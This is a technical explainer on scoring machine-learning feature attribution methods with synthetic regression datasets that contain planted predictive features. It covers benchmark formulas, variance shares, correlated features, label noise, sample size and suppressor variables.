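# Scoring feature attribution methods on synthetic regression data with planted predictive features

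## What is being scored, and why the data are synthetic

A feature attribution method scores each input to a trained machine-learning model by its contribution to the model's predictions. A bank might use one to see which facts about an applicant led a model to predict a loss. The scores are hard to check because nobody knows in advance which inputs a complicated model depends on. One common test therefore uses synthetic data. A researcher writes a formula that computes a target from a few chosen inputs, adds other inputs that have no effect on it, trains a model on the resulting data, and counts how many of the chosen inputs the attribution method ranks at the top.

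### Models, features and attributions

A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a price or a temperature, rather than a category. Its input is a row of numbers, each the value of one feature, such as floor area in a model of house prices. Each row of training data also has a target, the true value that the model should output. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring its predictions close to the targets. A linear model has one weight per feature, and anyone can read these weights directly. A neural network has thousands of parameters or more, arranged in layers with nonlinear steps between them, and no single parameter belongs to a single feature.

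An attribution is a number that represents how much one feature contributed to a prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it relative to a baseline, a second input that represents the absence of whatever the features measure. Common baselines are a row of zeros and the row of feature means. The methods below are all post-hoc, meaning that a user applies them after training without changing the model.

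Attributions can be local or global. A local attribution explains one prediction, for one row. A global attribution summarises a whole dataset, for instance by averaging the sizes of the local attributions over many rows. The two can differ sharply, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out. Suppose a model computes exactly x₀² and ignores everything else. On a row where x₀ happens to be 0, the slope is 0 and so is the contribution, and a correct local attribution gives nothing to the only feature that the model uses. (Some authors draw another distinction with the same two words. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call a method local if it describes tiny changes around an input, and global if it measures a feature's effect against a baseline.)

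### Seven methods

In the formulas, F(x) is the model's prediction for row x, xᵢ is the value of feature i, aᵢ is the attribution for feature i, and b is the baseline. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the prediction changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed.

Saliency is the oldest of the gradient methods here, and comes from work on image classifiers by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*:

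aᵢ = |∂F/∂xᵢ|

The attribution is how steeply the prediction changes with the feature at that row. The reasoning comes from linear models, where the size of a weight shows how much its feature matters. Near any row, a network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradients.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

It estimates how much of the prediction would be lost if the feature were set to zero. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order approximation, so it treats the slope as constant between the feature's value and zero.

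Slopes in a neural network are seldom constant. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so saliency and gradient times input both return 0, although x is the whole reason why the output is 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

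aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1. The attributions of all features always add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness.

DeepLIFT aims at the same total with less computation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, write each attribution as a distance times a multiplier:

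aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · mᵢ

The multiplier mᵢ replaces the gradient and is computed from finite differences between the input and the baseline. The method computes it in one backward pass through the network, using each nonlinear unit's change in output divided by its change in input. Ancona and colleagues found that the result is usually close to integrated gradients, though not in recurrent networks that multiply internal signals together.

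Feature ablation needs no gradients at all:

aᵢ = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

Ablation resets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the prediction moves. The idea goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Ablation can miss features that can replace one another. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje describe a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, resetting either one to a baseline of 0 leaves the output at 1, so ablation scores both at zero. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, with the same baseline, score each at 0.5.

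SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, the Shapley value:

aᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features other than i, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the values in S are known. The formula considers every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time, and averages how much the expected prediction changes when feature i is revealed. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so in practice software approximates the sum. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the weight times the feature's difference from its mean.

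LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model g around the row in question by minimising

Σ_z π(z) · (F(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

and takes the weights of g as the attributions. It generates many altered copies z of the row, each with a simplified description z′ that marks which features are present. It then fits a linear model to the predictions for those copies. The factor π(z) makes nearby copies count for more, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the number of features in g small.

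### Why real data cannot settle which method is right

Running several of these methods on one model is easy, but their results can conflict. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) is a free library of gradient-based and perturbation-based methods for PyTorch. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools at work. Almost always, 22 of them ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods contradict each other. Most judged disagreement by comparing the top features, typically the first five to ten, and 24 thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

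Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement among six methods on four real datasets. One of their models was a neural network that used seven features to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial tool, rates a defendant as a high or low risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated on multiple defendants. Agreement was higher on images, where LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95% of their top regions. But when the researchers showed practitioners conflicting attributions and asked how they chose between them, in 86% of the answers the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

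Some of the disagreement involves no error by anyone. Ancona and colleagues use a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Take a customer who puts 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, and suppose that the average customer puts in 990 and 20. The methods then give:

| Method | First investment | Second investment | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
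| Saliency | 1.05 | 10 | second investment |
| Gradient times input | 1,050 | 500 | first investment |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or ablation, zero baseline | 1,050 | 500 | first investment |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or ablation, mean baseline | 10.5 | 300 | second investment |
| SHAP | 10.5 | 300 | second investment |

Every number in the table is correct. An extra unit of money grows faster in the second investment, most of this customer's capital comes from the first, and the customer differs from the average mainly in the second. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) argue from simulations that differences of this kind, especially in the baseline, cause most of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues reported. This explanation is plausible for simple models, but their simulations left out correlated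 features and interactions between features, where methods could disagree for other reasons.

Even when the function is fully known, there may be no agreed answer to how much credit each feature deserves. For example, suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it evenly, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. A test can instead be built on whether the function uses a feature at all, which does have an agreed answer.

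On real data, even this simpler fact is unknown. Krishna and colleagues note that the true importance of features is usually unavailable in the applications where people want explanations. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about real-world datasets in *OpenXAI*, a public benchmark for attribution methods. They added a synthetic dataset to provide known answers for comparison.

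Attribution methods can be evaluated without an answer key, but each way of doing so has problems. One is to delete the features that a method ranks highest and see whether the prediction collapses. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, which could itself cause the collapse. They could find no empirical test that separated this effect from a badly behaved model or attribution method. Another is to look for consensus among methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) even lets developers control the amount of disagreement during training. That may make the tools less frustrating to use, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

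Ribeiro and colleagues partly solved this problem in 2016. They trained sparse logistic regression and decision tree classifiers on real product reviews, and limited them to at most ten features for any one review. A person can read these models directly, so the researchers knew which words each model used and could count how many an attribution method recovered. LIME recovered more than 90% on average. But this approach works only for models simple enough to need little explanation. To test attribution methods on neural networks, researchers instead built datasets in which they knew which features were predictive.

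### Planted features and the procedure

The smallest example comes from Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *ChaosMining*, a benchmark for attribution methods on data with many irrelevant inputs. Its target is

y = x₀², with inputs x₀, x₁, …, xₘ

The formula uses only x₀. Features that the formula uses to compute the target are called planted features, and the rest are noise features. The standard setting in *ChaosMining* has 100 noise features, so the model receives 101 numbers per row, and only x₀ carries any information about y. Let k be the number of planted features and d the total number of features, so here k = 1 and d = 101. The benchmark's 15 formulas each use between one and ten planted features.

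If the trained network reproduced x₀² perfectly, the test would be trivial, because most of the methods above would give every noise feature an attribution of exactly zero. In practice, the network is trained on a limited number of rows, so it fits accidental patterns in the noise features and responds to them slightly. The noise features then get small but nonzero attributions, and the test is whether the planted features still rank above them.

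The procedure is adapted from statistics, where researchers have long checked variable-selection methods by simulating data with known relevant variables.

1. Write a formula that computes a target from k chosen features.
2. Sample the data: draw random values for all d features and compute the target for each row, often with a little random error added.
3. Train a model on all d features, with no hint about which ones are planted.
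4. Apply the attribution method to the trained model, usually on rows held back from training.
5. Rank the features by the size of their attributions, either row by row or after averaging over rows.
6. Count how many of the k planted features are among the k highest-ranked, and divide by k.

The result is the overlap score, which Shi and colleagues call functional precision. They liken it to a measure that Krishna and colleagues use to compare the top-k lists of two attribution methods. The overlap score instead compares one method's list with the list of planted features. These are the features the formula uses, which are not necessarily the ones the trained model uses.

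## Building a regression dataset with planted features

A planted feature can be so weak that no model would learn it. In that case, an attribution method that ranks the feature low describes the model correctly but still loses points. Whether this happens depends on how the researcher generates the data: the formula, the distribution of the inputs, the number of noise features, the correlation between features, the random error in the target and the number of rows.

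Of the 15 formulas that Shi and colleagues wrote, six use a single feature, and the other nine use two, three, and so on up to ten. The generator draws every feature independently from the same bell-shaped normal distribution, centred on zero, and computes the target from the first k columns. Besides the 100 noise features, the default settings are label noise (random error in the target) of 0.01 and 10,000 rows, split 4:1 into 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. Some of the formulas are:

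| No. | Planted features | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | a² |
| 3 | 1 | 2/(a² + 1) − 1 |
| 4 | 1 | sin(a) |
| 7 | 2 | 0.25a³ + 0.75b² |
| 8 | 3 | 0.5a³ + 0.75b² + a·c |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5(a − b)² + 0.2(c + d·e)³ − 0.5 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.5(b − c)²/(a² + 1) + tan(d)·log(e² + 1) + 0.5cos(f)·sin(g) |

Each target is an explicit formula, so software can also compute its exact slopes and integrals. Shi and colleagues do this with the Python library SymPy, which lets them compare attributions with true values as well as count hits.

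The planted features always occupy the first columns in this design. If an attribution method gives many features equal values, a sorting routine may leave the tied features in column order, which would rank the planted features first even though the method didn't distinguish them from the others. Shuffling the columns removes this risk and is worth doing in any copy of the design.

### The formula

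The simplest target is a weighted sum of the features. The make_regression function in the Python library scikit-learn generates one. By default, it draws 100 standard normal features, gives ten of them random weights between 0 and 100, and gives the rest a weight of zero. With more rows than features and no label noise, a linear model recovers such a target exactly, so the data are mostly useful for testing whether the whole pipeline works.

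Some of the ten planted features are weak. The usual measure of a feature's strength is its share of the target's variance (the average squared distance from the mean). For a weighted sum of independent features with equal variances, this share is the feature's squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. The smallest of ten random weights is typically around 7, so that feature accounts for roughly 0.1% of the variance.

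Jerome Friedman's function of 1991 is a harder test and still a common one. scikit-learn's *make_friedman1* computes it as

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

There are ten features by default, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The formula uses five of them and combines two linear terms, a curved term and an interaction in which the effect of x₁ depends on x₂.

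All five planted features are strong enough to learn. Without noise, the target has a variance of about 23.8, of which the sine term supplies 47%, x₄ 35%, and x₃ and x₅ about 9% each. The function tests interactions less than it appears to, because most of the sine term's variance comes from the separate average effects of x₁ and x₂. Their interaction supplies only 7.5% of the total variance, so a model that only adds up one curve per feature could still explain the other 92.5%.

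Formula 8 in the table is more demanding because c appears only in the product a·c. Since a is negative as often as positive, raising c raises the target in half the rows and lowers it in the other half. A plot of the target against c therefore shows no trend, and a model has to learn the interaction to use c.

In rows where a is 0, however, c has no effect on the target, so it is planted in the dataset as a whole but irrelevant to those rows. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) criticize most earlier generators for tabular data because they fix each feature's relevance once for all rows. Their approach, developed for classifiers, changes parts of an input and records how the trained model's output changes, so the reference answer differs from row to row. An additive formula avoids part of the problem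 because one feature's effect never depends on the others. The effect can still depend on the feature's own value, as with x₀² when x₀ is 0.

### The input distribution

A formula does not by itself determine which features are strong. This is clearest in formula 13, which adds up rising powers:

y = a + b²/2 + c³/3 + d⁴/4 + e⁵/5 + f⁶/6 + g⁷/7 + h⁸/8

This formula has eight distinct features, the number that Shi and colleagues list for it. In the version printed in their paper, the seventh term uses f again and the eighth uses g, which makes only seven. This is probably a typo, but anyone who uses the benchmark should check the public code, since k is 8 if it is a typo and 7 if not. The calculation below assumes eight features and then gives the figures for seven.

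The second discrepancy, in how the inputs are drawn, matters far more. In the main text, Shi and colleagues draw them from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the appendix, the variance is 0.33, and values below −1 or above 1 are clipped to those limits.

For independent features and a sum of one-feature terms, the target's variance is the sum of the variances of the terms. Each term has the form xⁿ/n, and its variance is

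Var(xⁿ/n) = (E[x²ⁿ] − E[xⁿ]²) / n²

where E[…] is the average over the input distribution. For odd n the second average is zero, because positive and negative values cancel.

The clipped inputs have a variance of 0.33 before clipping, so their standard deviation is √0.33 = 0.574 and the limits of −1 and 1 lie 1.74 standard deviations from the mean. About 8.2% of values fall outside the limits and are set to exactly −1 or 1. Any even power of these values is 1, so they add 0.082 to the average of each even power. The rest of the average is the integral, from −1 to 1, of that power times the normal density. For x², the average is 0.202 + 0.082 = 0.284. The averages for the even powers from x² to x¹⁶ are 0.2840, 0.1813, 0.1452, 0.1277, 0.1175, 0.1110, 0.1064 and 0.1030.

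The first term then has a variance of 0.2840. The last has

(0.1030 − 0.1277²) / 64 = 0.00135

For a standard normal input, the average of x²ⁿ is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 1. The average of x⁸ is 1 · 3 · 5 · 7 = 105, and the average of x¹⁶ is 2,027,025. The first term has a variance of 1, and the last has

(2,027,025 − 105²) / 64 = 31,500

The complete results are:

| Term | Variance, clipped inputs | Share | Variance, standard normal inputs | Share |
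|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2840 | 83.1% | 1 | 0.003% |
| b²/2 | 0.0251 | 7.4% | 0.5 | 0.001% |
| c³/3 | 0.0161 | 4.7% | 1.7 | 0.005% |
| d⁴/4 | 0.0059 | 1.7% | 6 | 0.02% |
| e⁵/5 | 0.0047 | 1.4% | 37.8 | 0.1% |
| f⁶/6 | 0.0025 | 0.7% | 282.5 | 0.8% |
| g⁷/7 | 0.0022 | 0.6% | 2,758 | 8.0% |
| h⁸/8 | 0.0014 | 0.4% | 31,500 | 91.1% |
| Total | 0.342 | 100% | 34,587 | 100% |

The order of importance is almost completely reversed between clipped and standard normal inputs. With clipped inputs, a model that used only a, b and c would explain 95% of the variance and miss five of the eight planted features. With standard normal inputs, a model that used only g and h would explain 99% of the variance and miss six. Either model's predictions would look excellent, but a perfect attribution method would give most of the planted features a score of zero because the model doesn't use them.

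If the formula has seven features, as printed, the totals stay the same and only the allocation changes. The terms f⁶/6 and f⁷/7 are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and f's share is 1.4% with clipped inputs and 8.8% with standard normal ones. The eighth term's share is unchanged but is assigned to g.

It is unclear which distribution produced the published results. The dataset's description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, gives a variance of 1, which matches the main text. But formulas 11, 12 and 14 would be an odd choice for unclipped inputs, because they contain a tangent, which goes to infinity at about ±1.57. With standard normal inputs, more than a tenth of rows fall outside that range, the target has infinite variance, and the largest tangent among 10,000 rows will typically be in the thousands. Clipping the inputs at 1 keeps every tangent below 1.56.

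According to the description, the data values are also normalised. This may mean that a standard normal input is divided by three, though this is a guess. The standard deviation would then be 0.33, and the word "variance" in the appendix would be a mistake. The conclusion would change little, because a would account for about 92% of the variance and h for less than 0.1%.

### The number of noise features

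Shi and colleagues use "low signal-to-noise ratio" to mean that few features are predictive and many are irrelevant. They set the random error in the target separately. By default, between 1% and 9% of the features are predictive.

The noise features should have the same distribution as the planted ones, as they do here. Several attribution methods multiply a feature's slope by its value or by its distance from a baseline, so noise features on a larger scale would get larger attributions for the same slope. The test results would then depend partly on the choice of units.

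Each added noise feature is another chance for a feature to correlate with the target by accident. Over 8,000 training rows, the correlation between the target and an unrelated feature is typically about 1/√8,000, or 0.011, in absolute value. The largest of 100 such correlations is typically about 0.030, and a linear fit on that feature alone explains 0.030², or about 0.09%, of the target's variance.

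With clipped inputs, the weakest feature in formula 13 has a share of 0.4%, about four times the largest share that any noise feature has by chance. With standard normal inputs, feature a has a share of 0.003%, about one-thirtieth of that largest chance share, so some of the noise features would be much more useful to a model than feature a.

The comparison is rough. As a model fits the strong planted features, less of the target remains unexplained, and the accidental patterns shrink too. A model that had already fit the other seven terms perfectly could easily find a. However, a neural network can also fit accidental curves and combinations, which far outnumber accidental straight lines.

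### Correlation between features

All the generators so far draw independent features by default, but real features are rarely independent. For example, larger houses tend to have more rooms. Correlation makes the distinction between planted features and noise less clear, because a feature left out of the formula can still predict the target if it is correlated with one in the formula.

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) presents XAI-Bench, a generator that lets the user control how the features are distributed and correlated. In its basic setting, every feature is normal with variance 1, and one number, ρ, sets the correlation between every pair. The generator also offers mixtures of normal distributions, and multinomial features, which are counts that add up to a fixed total.

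There are four kinds of target. The linear target gives the features weights of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to d − 1. The piecewise linear target uses these weights when the feature values add up to more than zero and the reverse order otherwise, so the most important feature in one half of the data has no effect in the other. The piecewise constant target sums step functions, and the nonlinear additive target sums curves such as absolute values, cosines and exponentials.

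To see the effect of ρ, take the linear target with five features, whose weights are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. With ρ = 0, the target's variance is 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30, and the strongest feature contributes 53% of it. With ρ = 0.5, each pair of features also adds 2ρ times the product of its weights, for a total of 35. This raises the variance to 65, more than half of which comes from pairs and cannot be attributed to any single feature.

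The feature with weight 0 has no part in the formula. Its correlation with the target is nevertheless

0.5 · (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / √65 = 0.62

so a straight line through this feature alone would explain 38% of the target's variance. The feature with weight 1, which the formula does use, would explain 47% in the same way. A model trained on few rows has little to tell the two apart, and may come to rely on the first.

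Liu and colleagues found that attributions generally became less accurate as ρ increased. They measured accuracy by faithfulness, the correlation between a method's attributions and the change in the model's prediction when each feature in turn is replaced by values consistent with the other features. On the linear target, most methods scored above 0.9 with independent features. At ρ = 0.99, LIME's score had fallen by up to about 90%.

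XAI-Bench is designed to check the sizes of attributions. It has no ready-made overlap test, because only one feature in its linear target has a weight of zero. A researcher who wants to test both sizes and overlap can use its correlated inputs and set most of the weights to zero.

The correlations can also come from real data. Liu and colleagues measured how the 11 features in a wine quality dataset vary together, then generated new rows with the same pattern. They labelled each new row from the most similar real wines, so their synthetic dataset has no planted features. Computing the labels with a formula instead would keep the inputs realistic and make the predictive features known.

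| Generator | Features the formula uses | Inputs | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 1 to 10, with 100 noise features | independent, normal | finding a few features among many, with and without interactions |
| Friedman's function in scikit-learn | 5 of 10 | independent, uniform | separate effects of different shapes, and one mild interaction |
| make_regression | 10 of 100 | independent, normal | linear effects |
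| Linear target of Liu and colleagues | all but one | equally correlated, normal | sizes of attributions under correlation |

### Label noise

Random error in the target stands for everything that affects a real outcome but is missing from the data. It also limits how accurately a model can predict the target and gives the model something to overfit.

The amount of noise is hard to interpret unless it is labeled as a standard deviation or a variance. Shi and colleagues set it to 0.01 without saying which. In formula 13 with clipped inputs, the last term has a variance of 0.00135. If 0.01 is the standard deviation, the noise variance is 0.0001, and the term's variance is about 13 times larger. If 0.01 is the variance, it is about seven times larger than the term's variance, and larger than the variance of each of the last five terms.

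The default noise level for Friedman's function differs between software packages. The scikit-learn version adds no noise unless the user asks for it, while the R version, mlbench's *Benchmark Problem Friedman 1*, adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The resulting noise variance of 1 is small relative to the total variance of 23.8, but it is almost half the 2.08 contributed by x₅, the weakest planted feature. Results reported on "the Friedman data" may therefore come from tests of different difficulty.

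The same absolute noise is also larger relative to the target in some formulas than in others. A noise standard deviation of 0.01 is about 2% of the target's standard deviation in formula 13 with clipped inputs, and almost nothing with standard normal inputs. Liu and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every target to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A given amount of noise is then equally large relative to the target in every dataset, and a model that always predicts the mean has an average squared error of 1.

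### Sample size

More rows reduce the accidental matches between noise features and the target, and they do so in direct proportion. More noise features increase them, but slowly. The table gives the share of the target's variance that the strongest noise feature typically explains by accident, by the same calculation as above:

| Training rows | 10 noise features | 100 noise features | 1,000 noise features |
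|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.42% | 0.91% | 1.4% |
| 8,000 | 0.04% | 0.09% | 0.14% |

In formula 13 with clipped inputs, the best of 100 noise features would outdo f, g and h if there were only a tenth as many rows. A result at one sample size may not hold at another, even for the same formula, model and attribution method. Shi and colleagues vary the number of rows and the number of noise features separately, so readers can see the effect of each.

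Some targets need far more rows than others before their variance stabilizes. With standard normal inputs, about half of the average of h¹⁶ comes from values of h beyond 4 or −4. Only about one value in 16,000 is that extreme, so roughly half of all datasets with 10,000 rows contain none. When such a row occurs, its target is above 8,000, at least 44 standard deviations from the mean, and much of the training will go toward fitting it. Two datasets generated from the same formula and settings can therefore be quite different problems. This is another reason to limit the range of the inputs or avoid high powers.

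### Checking the planted features before training

All of this can go into one calculation that needs no model. For an additive formula with independent features, it is enough to compare the variances of the terms, as in the table for formula 13. For a formula with interactions, a more general version works:

share of feature i = E[(y − y⁽ⁱ⁾)²] / (2 · Var(y))

Here y is the target without label noise, and y⁽ⁱ⁾ is the target for the same row after redrawing only feature i at random. In practice, this means generating perhaps 100,000 rows, redrawing one column, recomputing the target, and averaging the squared changes. The result is called the total Sobol index. It assumes that the features are independent. If they are correlated, redrawing a column removes its correlation with the others, and there is no single correct way to divide the variance among the features.

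Formula 8 shows why the general version is necessary. With clipped inputs, the variance of its target is 0.174, of which the a³ term contributes 21%, the b² term 33% and the product a·c 46%. A check based only on each feature's average effect would give c a share of zero and discard it, whereas redrawing c gives it the full 46%. The share for a is 67% because a appears in both the a³ and a·c terms. The shares add up to more than 100% because the a·c term counts towards both a and c.

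It is therefore best to compute every planted feature's share before training, and to rescale or drop the features that are too weak to learn. There is no exact threshold, because it depends on the model as well as the data, but a share below that of the strongest accidental match is clearly too small. With 8,000 training rows and 100 noise features, a minimum share of 1% would be about ten times that level. By that standard, formula 13 with clipped inputs has five usable planted features: a, b, c, d and e.

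Dropping a feature requires deleting its term from the formula. If the term stays in while the feature moves to the list of noise features, a method that correctly finds the feature will lose a point.

Rescaling keeps all eight. Multiplying each term by the factor that gives it the same variance as the first produces

y = a + 1.68b² + 1.40c³ + 1.73d⁴ + 1.55e⁵ + 1.78f⁶ + 1.63g⁷ + 1.81h⁸

in which every feature carries one eighth of the variance. These factors hold only for the clipped inputs with variance 0.33, and any other distribution needs new ones.

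Although a and h have equal shares, a network will probably learn a sooner because its slope is the same everywhere. In about 78% of rows, h lies between −0.7 and 0.7, where h⁸ is below 0.06, so nearly all of its effect comes from the other rows. On most individual rows, a should therefore receive the higher attribution.

A researcher may also deliberately plant weak features to find out how faint an effect a method can detect. This design is reasonable as long as the researcher reports each feature's share of the variance next to the results. If a method misses a feature that accounts for 0.4% of the variance, the first explanation to consider is that the model never learned it.

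## Whose features count as correct: the data's or the model's

An attribution describes a trained model, but the answer key, a list of planted features, describes the data. The data truth is the set of features that the generating formula uses, and the model truth is the set that the trained model's output depends on. The overlap score compares an attribution with the data truth, so it measures the quality of the attribution method only as far as the two sets match. They may differ because a planted feature is too weak to learn, like h in formula 13, or because features are correlated. With correlated features, a perfect attribution can score worse than a random one.

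### A correct attribution that scores zero

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with four features, A, B, C and D. The labels depend only on A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model trained on these data may base its predictions on C and D and still be very accurate. An attribution method that ranks C and D highest would then describe the model correctly, but the test would count both features as errors.

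Suppose the target is y = A + B, every feature has a variance of 1, and the correlation within each pair is 0.99. A model that uses only C and D can explain 0.99², or 98%, of the target's variance. The correct attribution for this model has an overlap score of 0, a random ranking of the four features averages 0.5, and a method that wrongly credits A and B scores 1.

Agarwal and colleagues credit Faber and colleagues (2021) with showing that a trained model is not guaranteed to follow the intended answer key, and that more complex labelling rules make the problem worse. The underlying fact is that many models of the same type can be equally accurate while using different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001.

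*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case of a network ignoring a planted feature. Each image in the two-class dataset contained one object in the centre and another near the edge, and the researchers counted both as planted features. The trained network classified every training image correctly. The researchers then split each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network still classified all the edge-object images correctly, but its accuracy on the central-object images was 50%, which is chance level for two classes.

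This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the training set had only two images, one per class. Either object was enough to tell them apart, so the network didn't need to learn both. The experiment proves that perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model uses the planted features, but not that such failures are common. In a regression dataset with independent features, one planted feature can't replace another, so a model that ignores one always loses some accuracy.

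When columns are duplicated, the data can't determine the correct attribution. If C always equals A, the models A, C and (A + C)/2 make identical predictions on every row that can occur. Yet the correct attribution gives all the credit to A for the first model, all of it to C for the second, and half to each for the third. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) face this problem in *ExplainerPFN* because their tool estimates Shapley values from data and predictions without access to the model. They accept that it can't recover the values of any particular model, and aim instead for the most probable ones given the data.

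Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) acknowledge in *XAI-TRIS*, an image benchmark, that a model may use only some of the planted features and that an attribution showing this would be equally correct. One of their scores therefore doesn't penalise attributions for omitting planted features, but their overlap score does.

### Suppressor variables

In the examples so far, everyone can agree on which features the model uses. Suppressor variables are harder, because researchers disagree about what "use" means. A suppressor carries no information about the target by itself but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. The simplest case has a signal z and an independent disturbance n:

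x₁ = z + n, x₂ = n, y = z

Let z and n both be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A model with x₁ alone explains half of the target's variance, since the other half of x₁ is disturbance. A model with x₂ alone explains nothing, because n is independent of z. Together they are perfect:

x₁ − x₂ = z + n − n = z = y

The best model is therefore F(x) = x₁ − x₂, with weights of 1 and −1, although x₂ is uncorrelated with y.

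SHAP can give two different answers here because there are two ways to compute the average prediction when only some features are known. Marginal SHAP fills in the unknown features from the whole dataset, ignoring any correlation with the known ones. Conditional SHAP fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones. Take a row with z = 1 and n = 2, so that x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and the prediction is 1:

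| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients or ablation, zero baseline | 3 | −2 |
| Marginal SHAP | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Covariance of the feature with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Only Pattern, a global method, gives the suppressor x₂ zero attribution, because the output z covaries with x₁ but not with x₂. Conditional SHAP reduces the suppressor's attribution without removing it. The attribution to x₁ is larger in magnitude than the attribution to x₂ in about 65% of rows under marginal SHAP and in 75% under conditional SHAP, compared with 50% for a random ranking.

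Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived such results for a slightly more general classification problem in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. They found that gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP attribute importance to the suppressor. Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't help, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. In the example above, recording x₂ as n/2 would make its weight −2. An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same failure in several of these methods, but cautioned that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary between fields.

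Calling this a failure assumes that x₂ should get no credit. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target, because people who hear that a feature is "important" tend to assume such an association. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees age ranked among the most important features may wrongly conclude that older patients are at greater risk.

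Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, construct a case in which the misreading is absurd. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is grams of carbohydrate, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise. A hundred extra grams of carbohydrate raise the reading as much as diabetes does. For a given reading, a large breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely, and the Shapley values for carbohydrate come out negative. Taken at face value, they would suggest that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

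The opposing view is that a faithful attribution has to show the suppressor because the model uses it. In the model x₁ − x₂, changing x₂ from 2 to 0 while x₁ stays at 3 moves the prediction from 1 to 3. The sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues says that if an input and a baseline differ in just one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. No method can satisfy both this axiom and the association rule for this model.

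Haufe and colleagues reply that such models make it unclear what "using a feature" means, since the output x₁ − x₂ is statistically independent of x₂. If the disturbance n changes in the real world, x₁ and x₂ move together and the prediction stays the same. Sensitivity instead describes what happens when only one number in the model's input changes, and both descriptions are accurate. Haufe and colleagues grant that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, and deleting x₂ from this model would ruin its predictions.

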